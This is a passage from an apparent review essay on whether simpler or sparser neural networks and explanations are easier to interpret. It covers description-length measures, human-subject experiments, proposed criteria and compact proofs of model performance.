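### Length and ease of interpretation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to formalize the principle. They represent a network as a diagram of boxes and wires, and keep the diagram separate from the function each box computes. A reader should be able to work out what the whole network does from the explanations of the boxes and how the wires connect them. Each explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct its box's function to within a set error. The explanation "a mathematical function" fails this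 test, even though it is true of every box. Among the explanations that pass, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the least complex.

Complexity has two parts in their account. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the diagram and the function of each box, so it depends only on the network and the code. Interpretation complexity is the effort needed to relate those functions to concepts the reader already has, so it also depends on the reader.

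The worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16. The last column shows the result if each box or wire instead takes 80 bits, the length of a ten-character name.

| Diagram | Weights | Boxes and wires | Bits, at 16 per box or wire | Bits, at 80 per box or wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
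| One undivided matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Animal and colour paths that share a part | 208 | 10 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Separate paths | 200 | 9 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

At 16 bits, the diagram with separate paths has the shortest description and is the easiest to explain. Gauderis and colleagues say that the particular constants matter less than the direction of the inequality. Separate paths have a shorter description than shared ones however many bits a wire takes, since they need fewer weights and fewer wires. But once a box or wire takes 75 bits or more, the undivided matrix has the shortest description.

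Shortening the representation improves the explanation only if it saves more bits than it adds in interpretation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. It is easy to apply when the new parts are no harder to interpret than the old ones, as in their example, but much harder when a compact diagram contains unfamiliar parts, because nobody knows how to measure interpretation complexity in bits.

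Gauderis and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the code always gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. Any change that shortens the description then also satisfies the criterion. The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Using the result requires finding such a code first, and the only way to check a candidate is to find out how well people understand the networks to which it gives shorter descriptions. As Gauderis and colleagues point out, the code in the worked example does not meet the condition.

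They hope suitable codes exist, because the regularities a network exploits may often be the ones people use to understand the same task. They suggest codes that favour sparsity, low dimension and hierarchy. Their proofs do not depend on this hope. If it is wrong for some network, they expect the search for a simpler description to fail. But a search could also find a compact description that nobody can read, if code length tracks ease of interpretation less well than the code's designer believed.

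### The choice of language

Description length depends on the code, but Kolmogorov complexity partly solves this problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that for any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. This is because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other.

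But the translator may be long. A length of 100,000 bits is negligible for a network with a billion 16-bit weights, but it far exceeds the 4,600-bit difference between a sparse matrix at 27,400 bits and a rank-1 matrix at 32,000. The tutorial likewise notes that the theorem is of little use for small samples of data. An explanation that a person can read is necessarily short, so the theorem gives little help with the comparisons that matter most here.

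The plus-and-minus matrix from the first section shows how much the language can matter. Extended to 1,024 rows and columns, it has full rank and no zeros, and at one bit per entry it takes more than a million bits. But a short rule gives every entry. If we number the rows and columns in binary, starting from zero, an entry is −1 when its row and column numbers share a 1 in an odd number of places, and 1 otherwise. Stating this rule in English takes about 1,000 bits. The length also depends on what the reader knows, since someone familiar with Hadamard matrices needs only the name and size, and someone who has never met binary numbers would need a much longer explanation.

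In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) compared ways to measure the complexity of models that relate brain activity to features of a stimulus. They liked description length because it can be shorter for a sparse model than for a dense one with the same number of parameters. They saw its need for a coding scheme as the main drawback, and suggested that a different measure may be better when no scheme is natural.

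A more practical response is to choose several reasonable codes in advance and rely only on comparisons that come out the same in all of them. The dense matrix, at 16 million bits, has a longer description than the sparse one whether the positions take 11,400 bits or 20,000. But whether the sparse matrix or the rank-1 matrix has the shorter description depends on the code. The codes researchers find reasonable may also all share a feature that has nothing to do with readers, such as adding bits for each weight but none for unfamiliarity.

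### A short program and a long table

Even if everyone agreed on a language, a short description could still be hard to use. The hash function SHA-256 turns any message into 256 bits by dividing it into blocks and putting each block through 64 rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations. A program of about 2,500 characters, or 20,000 bits, can do this. Its outputs for a million different messages take up 256 million bits, so by the MDL principle the program is an excellent theory of them.

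Yet nobody can predict an output by reading the program. Changing one letter of the message changes about half of the output bits, and the only known way to find out which ones is to carry out the whole calculation. A person could do this on paper and explain every step, but would have no better explanation of why the first bit is 1 and not 0 than the full list of steps.

A long table can still be easy to use. A printed telephone directory with 100,000 entries of 40 characters takes 32 million bits, but a reader can find any name with about 17 comparisons because the names are in alphabetical order. Similarly, the table of token-pair scores in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse networks takes 67 million bits at 16 bits per score, but a reader can look up any pair directly.

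One reply is that training rewards a neural network for finding patterns that help it predict, whereas cryptographers designed SHA-256 to destroy any pattern that might help someone predict its output. This makes description length more plausible as a rule of thumb for trained networks. But the rule then depends on how those networks are trained, and a short description is not enough by itself to make something interpretable. In the artificial data of Mencattini and colleagues, the concepts were as simple as possible, and the most compact dictionaries still mixed them.

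Requiring an explanation for each part does not exclude the hash function either. Every box in its diagram would be a familiar operation, such as adding two numbers, and the diagram would be fairly small, so both parts of the complexity that Gauderis and colleagues define would be low. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity and so are a poor model of people. They point to epiplexity as an alternative, which measures how much structure an observer with limited computing capacity can extract.

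Counting the reader's steps would separate the two examples, since the directory takes about 17 steps and the hash function takes thousands. But someone would have to decide how many bits a step is worth, and the answer will differ between a reader with a pencil and a reader with a computer. One could instead measure the length of a proof about what the network does, which includes the reasoning as well as the description.

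Defenders of description length can also propose counting only the few directory entries that a user reads. This would give a short description to the directory, for which one seems appropriate, but also to the worthless decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, which has a separate component for every input in the dataset. Both are tables with one relevant entry per query. The directory lists everyone it is meant to cover, but the decomposition is meant to explain a network that also responds to inputs outside the dataset, and we can't detect this difference by counting bits on the listed inputs.

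## Whether people follow smaller models better

Experiments with people can measure the effort it takes to understand a model, which description length leaves out. The largest experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and mostly used models with a handful of inputs. Experiments on the latents of sparse autoencoders are more recent, and several had only two or three participants.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

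Someone who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms, and almost always the same model prediction. They differed in whether their model used two of the facts or all eight, and in whether they could see its coefficients.

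In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input model with its coefficients made the most accurate guesses. This model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which is easy to remember. But people who saw all eight coefficients made the least accurate guesses, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same result in a second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices.

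Being able to predict the simple model didn't lead people to make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have made smaller errors if they had copied the model's prediction. But those who saw the two-input model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than those with the eight-input black box followed that model's predictions.

The model also made a mistake that participants could have caught. It ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who saw the model's coefficients corrected this price less than people who did not. The researchers suggest that people who could not see the coefficients expected the model to account for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. They still had this low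 guess in front of them when they estimated the price themselves, which may have made their estimates more accurate.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the price. The fourth, with 800 people, left out the step of guessing the model's prediction. The coefficients again made people worse at correcting the price, but not when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself.

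The researchers had designed the odd apartments using the same coefficients, which let them see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Visible weights can therefore help people search for a model's failures, even if they are a distraction when estimating a price.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) instead tested whether people could tell which model is more accurate. It found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation mattered (estimated effect 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). Fewer inputs clearly helped people only to predict a model's output, and only when they could see its coefficients.

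### New concepts and longer rules

Some kinds of complexity slow readers more than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to use written rules about which foods or medicines suit an alien, a subject nobody knows about beforehand. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed responses from the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and did not take too long over any one answer.

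| Addition to the rules | Extra seconds per answer, foods | Extra seconds per answer, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One term in each line's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. None of these additions had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants took longer when the task was harder.

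A new concept in this experiment was a combination of conditions, such as "calm, or nodding in the sun". Some rule sets defined each combination once and gave it a name, while others wrote it out in full wherever it appeared. Names made the lines shorter, but readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the rule sets that used names.

A sparse dictionary also shortens the description of each input by introducing concepts that the reader has to learn. The comparison is inexact because readers can reuse a dictionary's concepts many times, but they had little chance to reuse concepts in the experiment, where every question was about a different alien.

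### Carrying out every operation

A person can also work through a model's whole calculation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested this with 1,000 people and analysed responses from 930. The models had two to five inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. Participants followed a decision tree as a flowchart. For logistic regression (a weighted sum that gives a probability) and a tiny neural network, they filled in a worksheet one multiplication at a time. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier work but had no blanks for redoing it.

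| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. The neural network's 54% was too close to guessing to be evidence of any ability. So people could carry out the network's steps with some success and still have little idea what a small change to its input would do. This may be partly because many had made mistakes in the first calculation, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some had not understood the task.

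Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performs on a given input. One decision tree in their paper needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as the number rose only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. But only the neural networks needed that many, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model rather than the number of operations.

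The blog post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* proposes a stricter test, in which a person studies an algorithm for a few hours and then has to run it with only a pen and blank paper. Nobody could memorise large tables of weights in that time, so the person would have to find a shorter procedure. Slack and colleagues' participants didn't need one, because the worksheet gave them every weight. Even passing this stricter test wouldn't guarantee that the person could explain the algorithm, since someone who had only learned the steps of SHA-256 could pass it.

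### Networks with a sparse last layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested whether sparsity helps people understand a full-size image classifier. They kept every layer of a ResNet-50 except the last, which scores each class as a weighted sum of 2,048 features. They replaced it with a sparse layer that used about 20 features per class. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

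Participants saw pictures of five features that the network used to recognise a class, and the features' weights, but were not told which class it was. They then chose which of three photographs the network would rate most likely to belong to that class. Over 1,000 tasks for each version, they were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one; guessing would give 33%.

Both versions used features from the same network, so the difference came from how the last layer weighted them. Five features also account for much less of a dense layer's decision than of a sparse layer's. When Wong and colleagues let each layer use only its ten largest weights per class, the sparse layer's accuracy was 69.8%, but the dense layer's fell to 58.5%. The experiment therefore supports sparsity for readers who will look at only a few features. It doesn't show whether people would understand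 the dense layer if they had time to study more of it.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could see what caused the sparse network's mistakes. In over 30% of its errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Participants saw the photograph, a picture of this feature and a picture of the main feature for the right class, without either label. They said the feature behind the error matched the photograph in 71% of cases, and matched it better than the other feature did in 60%. When a random feature took its place, the figures were 17% and 11%. People could often see why the network had gone wrong, but we can't attribute this to sparsity because the comparison was with a random feature and not with a dense layer.

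The researchers also used the sparse layer to find an error themselves. They examined a toxic-comment classifier that its developers had trained not to treat mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. With a sparse last layer, they could see that the classifier now treated such words as evidence *against* toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse version's answer to "non-toxic" 74% of the time. The same edits worked 62% of the time on the original classifier, so it had the same fault.

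Only the last layer of these networks was sparse. A reader can learn which features led to a decision, but the earlier layers that compute the features are as hard to follow as before.

### Sparse attention and units in vision models

In a model with attention, sparsity can mean that each step draws on only a few positions in the text. The words at those positions may not be the ones behind the model's decision, because attention usually acts on internal representations that each mix information from many words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sparse attention identifies the words that matter in three text classification tasks, without human participants. On film reviews, making attention sparser weakened the correlation between the attention a word received and its measured importance to the answer. A reader who relied on the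 few highlighted positions could therefore get a simpler but less accurate picture of the decision.

Meister and colleagues also write that sparser attention spread importance over more words, but the correlations they report have the opposite sign. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. They found no evidence that sparse attention is easier to interpret and asked for concrete reasons before anyone assumes it is.

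More recent work is more optimistic. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits training for sparse attention with making attention patterns interpretable. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers that add two-digit numbers correctly. The ordinary one spreads its attention widely. The sparse one first attends to the digits it has to add, then to the carried digit if there is one. This pattern is easy to follow, but the researchers judged its interpretability themselves, on a task whose method they already knew.

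*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could interpret single units of vision models, using psychophysical experiments (controlled tests of perception). Units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data, and neither the architecture nor the training method made them easier. These results suggest that people should not expect a network to have readable units unless it was designed to have them, but they don't show that units in smaller models are easier to interpret. The experiments relied on the assumption that features line up with single units, so they could not measure how readable a feature is when the network spreads it over several.

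### Latents and automated scores

Most of the recent tests with people concern the latents of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used an intruder test, which Doshi-Velez and Kim trace to a 2009 study of topic models. Participants see several passages that activate a latent and have to find the one that does not. Across 56 latents, they succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their success rate was 78% when the other passages activated the latent most strongly, and it was lower but still above chance when the activations were weaker.

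A language model given the same test ranked the latents in much the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that a language model can replace people in this test, which needs no written description of the latent.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested descriptions of 50 latents by having three people read each description and choose which of two similar texts activated the latent. With the best method for writing descriptions, they chose correctly for 43.67 of the 50 latents on average, while guessing would average 25.

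*C²R* (2026) had three people each make 450 predictions about where 30 latents would be active, and compared these with predictions from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The people and GPT-5-mini agreed on 97.3% of predictions, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. This can happen if, for example, nearly all latents score between 0.9 and 1, so that a few disagreements change their order. GPT-5-mini may therefore be more reliable for judging single passages than for deciding which of two good latents is clearer. The latents came from SAEs with five different values of L0, but the study aimed to validate GPT-5-mini as a judge. Testing the effect of L0 would require comparing how well people predict the latents at each value.

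In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 latents without seeing the automated scores. The correlation between their ratings was 0.865. This measures how consistent the two researchers were, not whether the explanations were true, since both could find a false explanation plausible.

A test can also have weaknesses even when its automated scores agree with people's. Automated scores are often as high for random networks as for trained ones. People taking the same test would probably also find it easy to predict when a latent is active if it responds to a single word, whether or not the network had learned anything.

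Testing people is slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants worked out what two latents of a vision model responded to, then predicted how active each latent would be on other images. This took 25 minutes on average, even though the latents were simple (tree branches and bodies of water) and the researchers had reduced the activation scores to low, medium and high.

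Predicting activity or outputs is also an incomplete measure of understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that a participant might learn to associate a highlighted shape with an answer without understanding the model's rule. It tested explanations that highlight parts of an input, with deliberately introduced errors. People did little better than chance whether the explanations were 70% or 55% correct. A more correct explanation therefore doesn't always help, and a test of prediction may not distinguish between two flawed ones.

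### From a few inputs to millions of weights

These results only partly carry over to large networks. The apartment model's inputs had familiar meanings, whereas people studying a language model must first work out what its latents or neurons represent. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that learning new concepts may take more effort than reading a longer explanation. Eight coefficients already made it harder for people to predict a linear model's output, so a list of 32 active latents for every token is unlikely to help most people unless something directs them to the ones that matter.

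Operation counts carry over least well to language models. Rebuilding one activation of GPT-2 small from 32 SAE latents takes 24,576 multiplications, far more than Slack and colleagues' participants could manage. Researchers rely on descriptions of the latents instead of doing this arithmetic. Only the smallest circuits, such as the nine-edge circuit that closes strings, could be worked through on a worksheet.

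The participants also differ from the people who interpret networks. Most of the large experiments briefly tested members of the public, while the researchers who studied weight-sparse transformers spent about a day on each circuit. Specialists might handle more complexity, and they are usually looking for failures. But their judgement that a circuit makes sense is weaker evidence than a test on readers who did not help find it.

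Tests of this kind are hard to find for circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that researchers often treat human judgement as the gold standard, but that it is too slow for automated research. The paper instead compares AI agents' explanations with those in six earlier circuit studies. This measures whether the agents agree with the earlier researchers, but not whether either explanation helps a reader predict what the network will do.

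Even someone who understood a circuit perfectly might miss the network's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that many circuits reproduce a model's correct answers much better than its particular wrong answers. In the apartment experiments, people overlooked a mistake that the coefficients could have revealed, whereas these circuits lack the information needed to predict many of the model's mistakes. The paper therefore recommends testing whether a circuit gives the same wrong answers as the model.

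The closest thing to a human test of bit-width is a study of how language models explain their own answers. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, 48 people each rated 15 explanations on two scales. The explanations came from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, at full and reduced precision. People judged what the models wrote, so their ratings don't measure whether a network with fewer bits per weight is easier to understand.

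The evidence on rank comes from mathematics, researchers' own interpretations of the parts they found, and language models' ratings of rank-1 updates. It is not yet known whether people can predict the effects of a rank-1 update better than those of a rank-8 update.

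## What a valid simplicity criterion requires

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes it as a common assumption that a smaller explanation is a better one. A measure of size becomes a criterion when someone uses it to conclude that one network or explanation is more interpretable than another. To support that conclusion, a criterion should meet seven conditions:

1. It comes with a statement of what the description covers and how much of the network's behaviour it keeps.
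2. The description still holds when someone removes or changes parts of the network.
3. The cost includes the whole description, with its dictionary and the interactions between parts.
4. Nobody can satisfy it just by moving complexity somewhere else.
5. It stays the same when someone rewrites the network without changing the computation, unless there is a good reason to prefer one way of writing it.
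6. Random networks and nonsense tasks get poor marks.
7. It predicts how well readers understand the network.

Some of these conditions concern faithfulness rather than size. One could instead measure faithfulness and size separately, as long as nobody draws conclusions about interpretability from size alone.

### Fixing what the description has to do

Descriptions of a network can be compared by size only if they preserve the same amount of its behaviour, because otherwise an empty description would always be the simplest. Gao and colleagues met this condition by comparing circuits at the same loss, and Gauderis and colleagues by requiring a minimum level of faithfulness before comparing complexity. The inputs used to measure faithfulness also matter. Errors on ordinary data show how well an explanation matches the network's normal behaviour, while errors on altered activations show whether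 it correctly identifies the causes.

Choosing which behaviour an explanation must reproduce is a judgement, and average accuracy can hide failures on the cases that matter most. Suppose an explanation reproduces a network's answers on 99.9% of inputs, but the network gives dangerous advice on the other 0.1%. Someone checking the network for safety would need a longer explanation that covers those inputs. Stating an explanation's scope clearly lets readers see what it leaves out, though it doesn't settle how much the explanation should cover.

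Under the intervention condition, if certain parts of a network cause a behaviour, changing those parts should change the behaviour predictably. A decomposition with a separate component for every input fails this test, and so did some of Drori's circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a strict version for circuits, called completeness. If we remove any set of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the full network, the two should still behave alike. A circuit with 12 nodes has 4,096 such sets, but one with 200 neurons has about 10⁶⁰, so researchers can only test a sample or search for the worst cases.

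A wrong explanation can also pass intervention tests. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examines networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. An earlier study had proposed an explanation of such networks and supported it with interventions. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which that explanation could not hold, and the results still appeared to support it.

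The outcome also depends on how researchers match the steps of an explanation to a network's activations. Gauderis and colleagues cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) for the result that any explanation can fit any network if the matching function can be arbitrarily complicated. This is partly because, as that paper proves, a transformer block with random weights almost surely gives different outputs for different inputs. The information an explanation needs is therefore still in the activations, and a complicated enough function can extract it. Intervention tests therefore have to limit the matching function, for example by requiring it to be linear, but that limit is itself an assumption about what counts as simple.

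### Counting the whole cost

A lookup table seems simple only if we don't count its entries, and a description of a network can likewise seem simple because it leaves out interactions between the network's parts. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares linear and nonlinear steps. If a network multiplies by ten matrices in a row, each 1,000 by 1,000, we can replace them all with one matrix of a million numbers. If a nonlinear function comes between each pair, we can no longer combine them and generally need all ten million numbers. A list of the features that enter and leave a nonlinear layer therefore omits how the layer turns one set into the other, which may be the most complicated part.

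How much of a description a simplicity criterion should count depends on the explanation's stated scope. A reader who wants to know how a network closes one kind of string needs only the parts involved in that, just as someone using a telephone directory seldom needs all of it. But if an explanation claims to cover every input, the criterion should count every part that some input requires.

Complexity can also move into a form that the measure doesn't capture. Making latents binary seems to have moved information from their activation strengths into a few latents that activate very often, and Zhang's pruned networks had circuits with fewer weights but slightly more nodes. Gauderis and colleagues describe two general versions of this problem. Splitting a part into simpler pieces adds connections between them, and if the diagram gets too large, nobody can work out how the pieces behave together.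 Replacing linear parts with nonlinear ones can also shorten a description while making each part harder to interpret.

Every useful explanation moves complexity somewhere. The description "active on digits except in dates" is short because readers already know what a date is. Moving complexity into a familiar concept really simplifies an explanation, and so does introducing a new concept that readers will use often enough to justify learning it. No existing measure distinguishes these simplifications from merely hiding the complexity. Until one does, researchers can at least report several measures together and check whether one rises when another falls.

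### Rewriting the network

If a measure changes when we rotate the coordinates between two linear steps, it partly measures how someone chose to write the network down. The same is true if it changes when we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights.

Deciding which rewrites leave the computation the same is harder. A network that sorts a list and one that looks for duplicates can give identical answers, but an explanation of how they work should distinguish them. Requiring invariance under every change that preserves the outputs would therefore be too strong. Gauderis and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal by Barbiero and colleagues to define interpretability through four symmetries, and object that an ordinary trained network may not have them. A more modest approach is to list the permitted rewrites, such as changes of coordinates between linear steps,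 and to justify a preferred basis, such as the neurons, where the architecture provides one.

### Controls and readers

Automated interpretability scores are often as high for random networks as for trained ones, and Drori's search found a circuit for a nonsense task. Without a control, then, neither a high score nor the discovery of a circuit is evidence of learning.

Some untrained networks should not score poorly, however. A network whose weights are all zero always gives the same output, so it is easy to explain completely. The condition should apply to claims about what a network has *learned*, which should be measured by the improvement over a control. If the latents of a trained network score 0.80 and those of a random network score 0.75, only the difference of 0.05 could be evidence of learned structure.

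The last condition follows from the meaning of "interpretable". The program for SHA-256 is short but fails this condition. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, using named concepts shortened the lines but slowed readers down.

Even if people have to validate a criterion, using it is faster than asking people about every latent. A measure that predicted readers' performance on a few hundred latents could then rank millions of them. It would have to be tested again for a different kind of network or reader, since a measure that works for specialists may fail for the public.

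### A measure that is invariant and depends on readers

The conditions about rewrites and readers seem to conflict. Readers understand some ways of writing a computation better than others, but an invariant measure must give every version the same score. For example, the plane of French and plural words was easy to read in only one of its two coordinate systems. Gauderis and colleagues note that researchers have had more success reducing representation complexity, which doesn't depend on the reader, than interpretation complexity, which does.

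We can satisfy both conditions, at least in principle, by scoring a computation according to its most readable form:

cost of a computation = lowest cost to the reader among all equivalent forms

Suppose readers need two minutes to understand the plane in the clear coordinates and twenty minutes in the mixed ones. Both versions then get a score of two minutes, because either can be turned into the other. The score depends on the reader but not on how the network is written. It may differ between a mathematician and a beginner without violating the condition about rewrites.

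The most readable form of a network is hard to find. An encrypted letter is equivalent to the original for anyone with the key, but unreadable to everyone else. If we count the effort of finding the most readable form, the starting form matters again. If we leave it out, we may call a network interpretable although nobody knows how to interpret it. Researchers also can't try every form, so they can report only the most readable one found so far. The effort needed to read that form is an upper limit on the effort the best form would require.

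### How compact proofs work

The compact-proof method judges an explanation by how much it helps someone prove that a network performs well. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running such a network on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should make a much shorter proof possible without weakening the guarantee too much.

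Each network has a single attention head. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the head copies the numbers it attends to. On the input (10, 40, 25, 7), nearly all the attention goes to 40. On (39, 40, 39, 39), 40 gets only about 53%, still more than the three 39s combined.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to design shorter proofs. One relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the input (12, 40, 7, 25), the largest number is 40 and the last is 25. To prove that a network is right on this input, it is enough to check inputs made from 40, 25 and 12 and inputs made from 40, 25 and 7. The proof therefore only has to consider combinations of three numbers, and there are at most 262,144 of these. Even shorter proofs consider two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the others. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

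| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without rearranging the sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two numbers, with a low-rank approximation of the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |

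The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and guarantees almost as high an accuracy. A proof with no operations is also possible, but it guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

Rearranging the sums helps because it avoids combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one quantity is 0 or 10 depending on y, and another is 0 or −10 depending on the same y, plus or minus 1 depending on z. The y terms cancel, so the sum is never below −1. Minimising the two quantities separately gives 0 and −11, for a total of −11. Moving the part that depends on y from the second quantity to the first before minimising gives 0 and −1, for the correct total of −1. This rearrangement requires some understanding of the network, because we have to know which parts barely vary with one of their inputs. It also requires skill at writing proofs, so a poor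 score may reflect a lack of that skill rather than a bad explanation.

The last row of the table shows that a lower-rank explanation can have a longer proof. The matrix of attention scores is very close to rank 1, since its strongest component is about 620 times larger than the next. Approximating it by a low-rank matrix roughly halved the number of dimensions that the explanation left unexplained, from about 8,000 to 4,000, but made the proof longer and its guarantee slightly weaker.

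### What the proofs add to other tests

Compact proofs meet several of the conditions unusually well. Each proof specifies the set of inputs, the property and the guaranteed level. Its length includes checking every part and interaction, so treating part of a network as a black box generally makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues exclude from this length the written argument that a proof strategy is valid, but any reasonable argument is short compared with the network's weights. The proof must also allow for the most harmful values the unexplained parts could take, which is stricter than removing those parts at random. Because the guarantee concerns the full network, a circuit for a nonsense task would receive no credit.

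Wu and colleagues used the method to compare explanations of the networks that combine reorderings. Each network has 120 possible reorderings for each of its two inputs, or 14,400 pairs. The proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
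4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

If the margin is 5 and the scores can shift by at most 3 relative to each other, the real network must be right. If they could shift by 6, the pair doesn't count toward the guarantee, even if the network gets it right. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

Wu and colleagues propose that the networks represent reorderings by how they permute a set of evenly arranged points in space. Because this arrangement is symmetric, a single run of the idealised network establishes the margin for all 14,400 pairs. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and gave no guarantee for about half. The earlier explanation, which had passed the intervention tests, gave no guarantee for any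 network.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a guarantee and found that many didn't fit the new explanation either, so the failed proofs had exposed real gaps in their understanding. They still treat a guarantee of 0% as only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and someone else might have found a better proof. The earlier explanation was partly right, although its score doesn't reflect this.

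### Where the proofs stop scaling

Yip and colleagues extended the method to the nonlinear layer of a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had found simple features on both sides of this layer but checked what happened in between by trying all the inputs. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. This let them prove an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every input. The limit was 48–70% of the correct value, depending on which part of the calculation they considered, while the actual error was 3–5%. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

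The same difficulty grows with every step of a network. Suppose each of 100 steps either multiplies or divides a quantity by 1.1. If the steps vary at random, the quantity typically changes by a factor of less than 3, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a factor of nearly 14,000. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, approximating the matrix of attention scores as a whole caused little error. When they approximated each of its component matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the guarantee became worthless.

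They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't accumulate. If so, a network would count as complicated by proof length even when its main mechanism is simple and the rest is harmless noise. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would mean giving up certainty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models with more noise from superposition.

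Compact proofs face other obstacles. Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because they couldn't check every case for longer ones. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof that covers how the head copies numbers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) pursues compact proofs with crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries whose latents several layers share. This should make proofs easier than using a separate SAE for each layer, but a formal proof would still require an understanding of one part of attention that the study doesn't provide. A proof about a language model would also need a precise definition of good performance, which is much harder to give than "outputs the largest number".

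No study has tested whether people better understand networks that have shorter proofs. A computer checks the millions of operations in these proofs, and nobody reads them.

### Simplicity as one virtue among several

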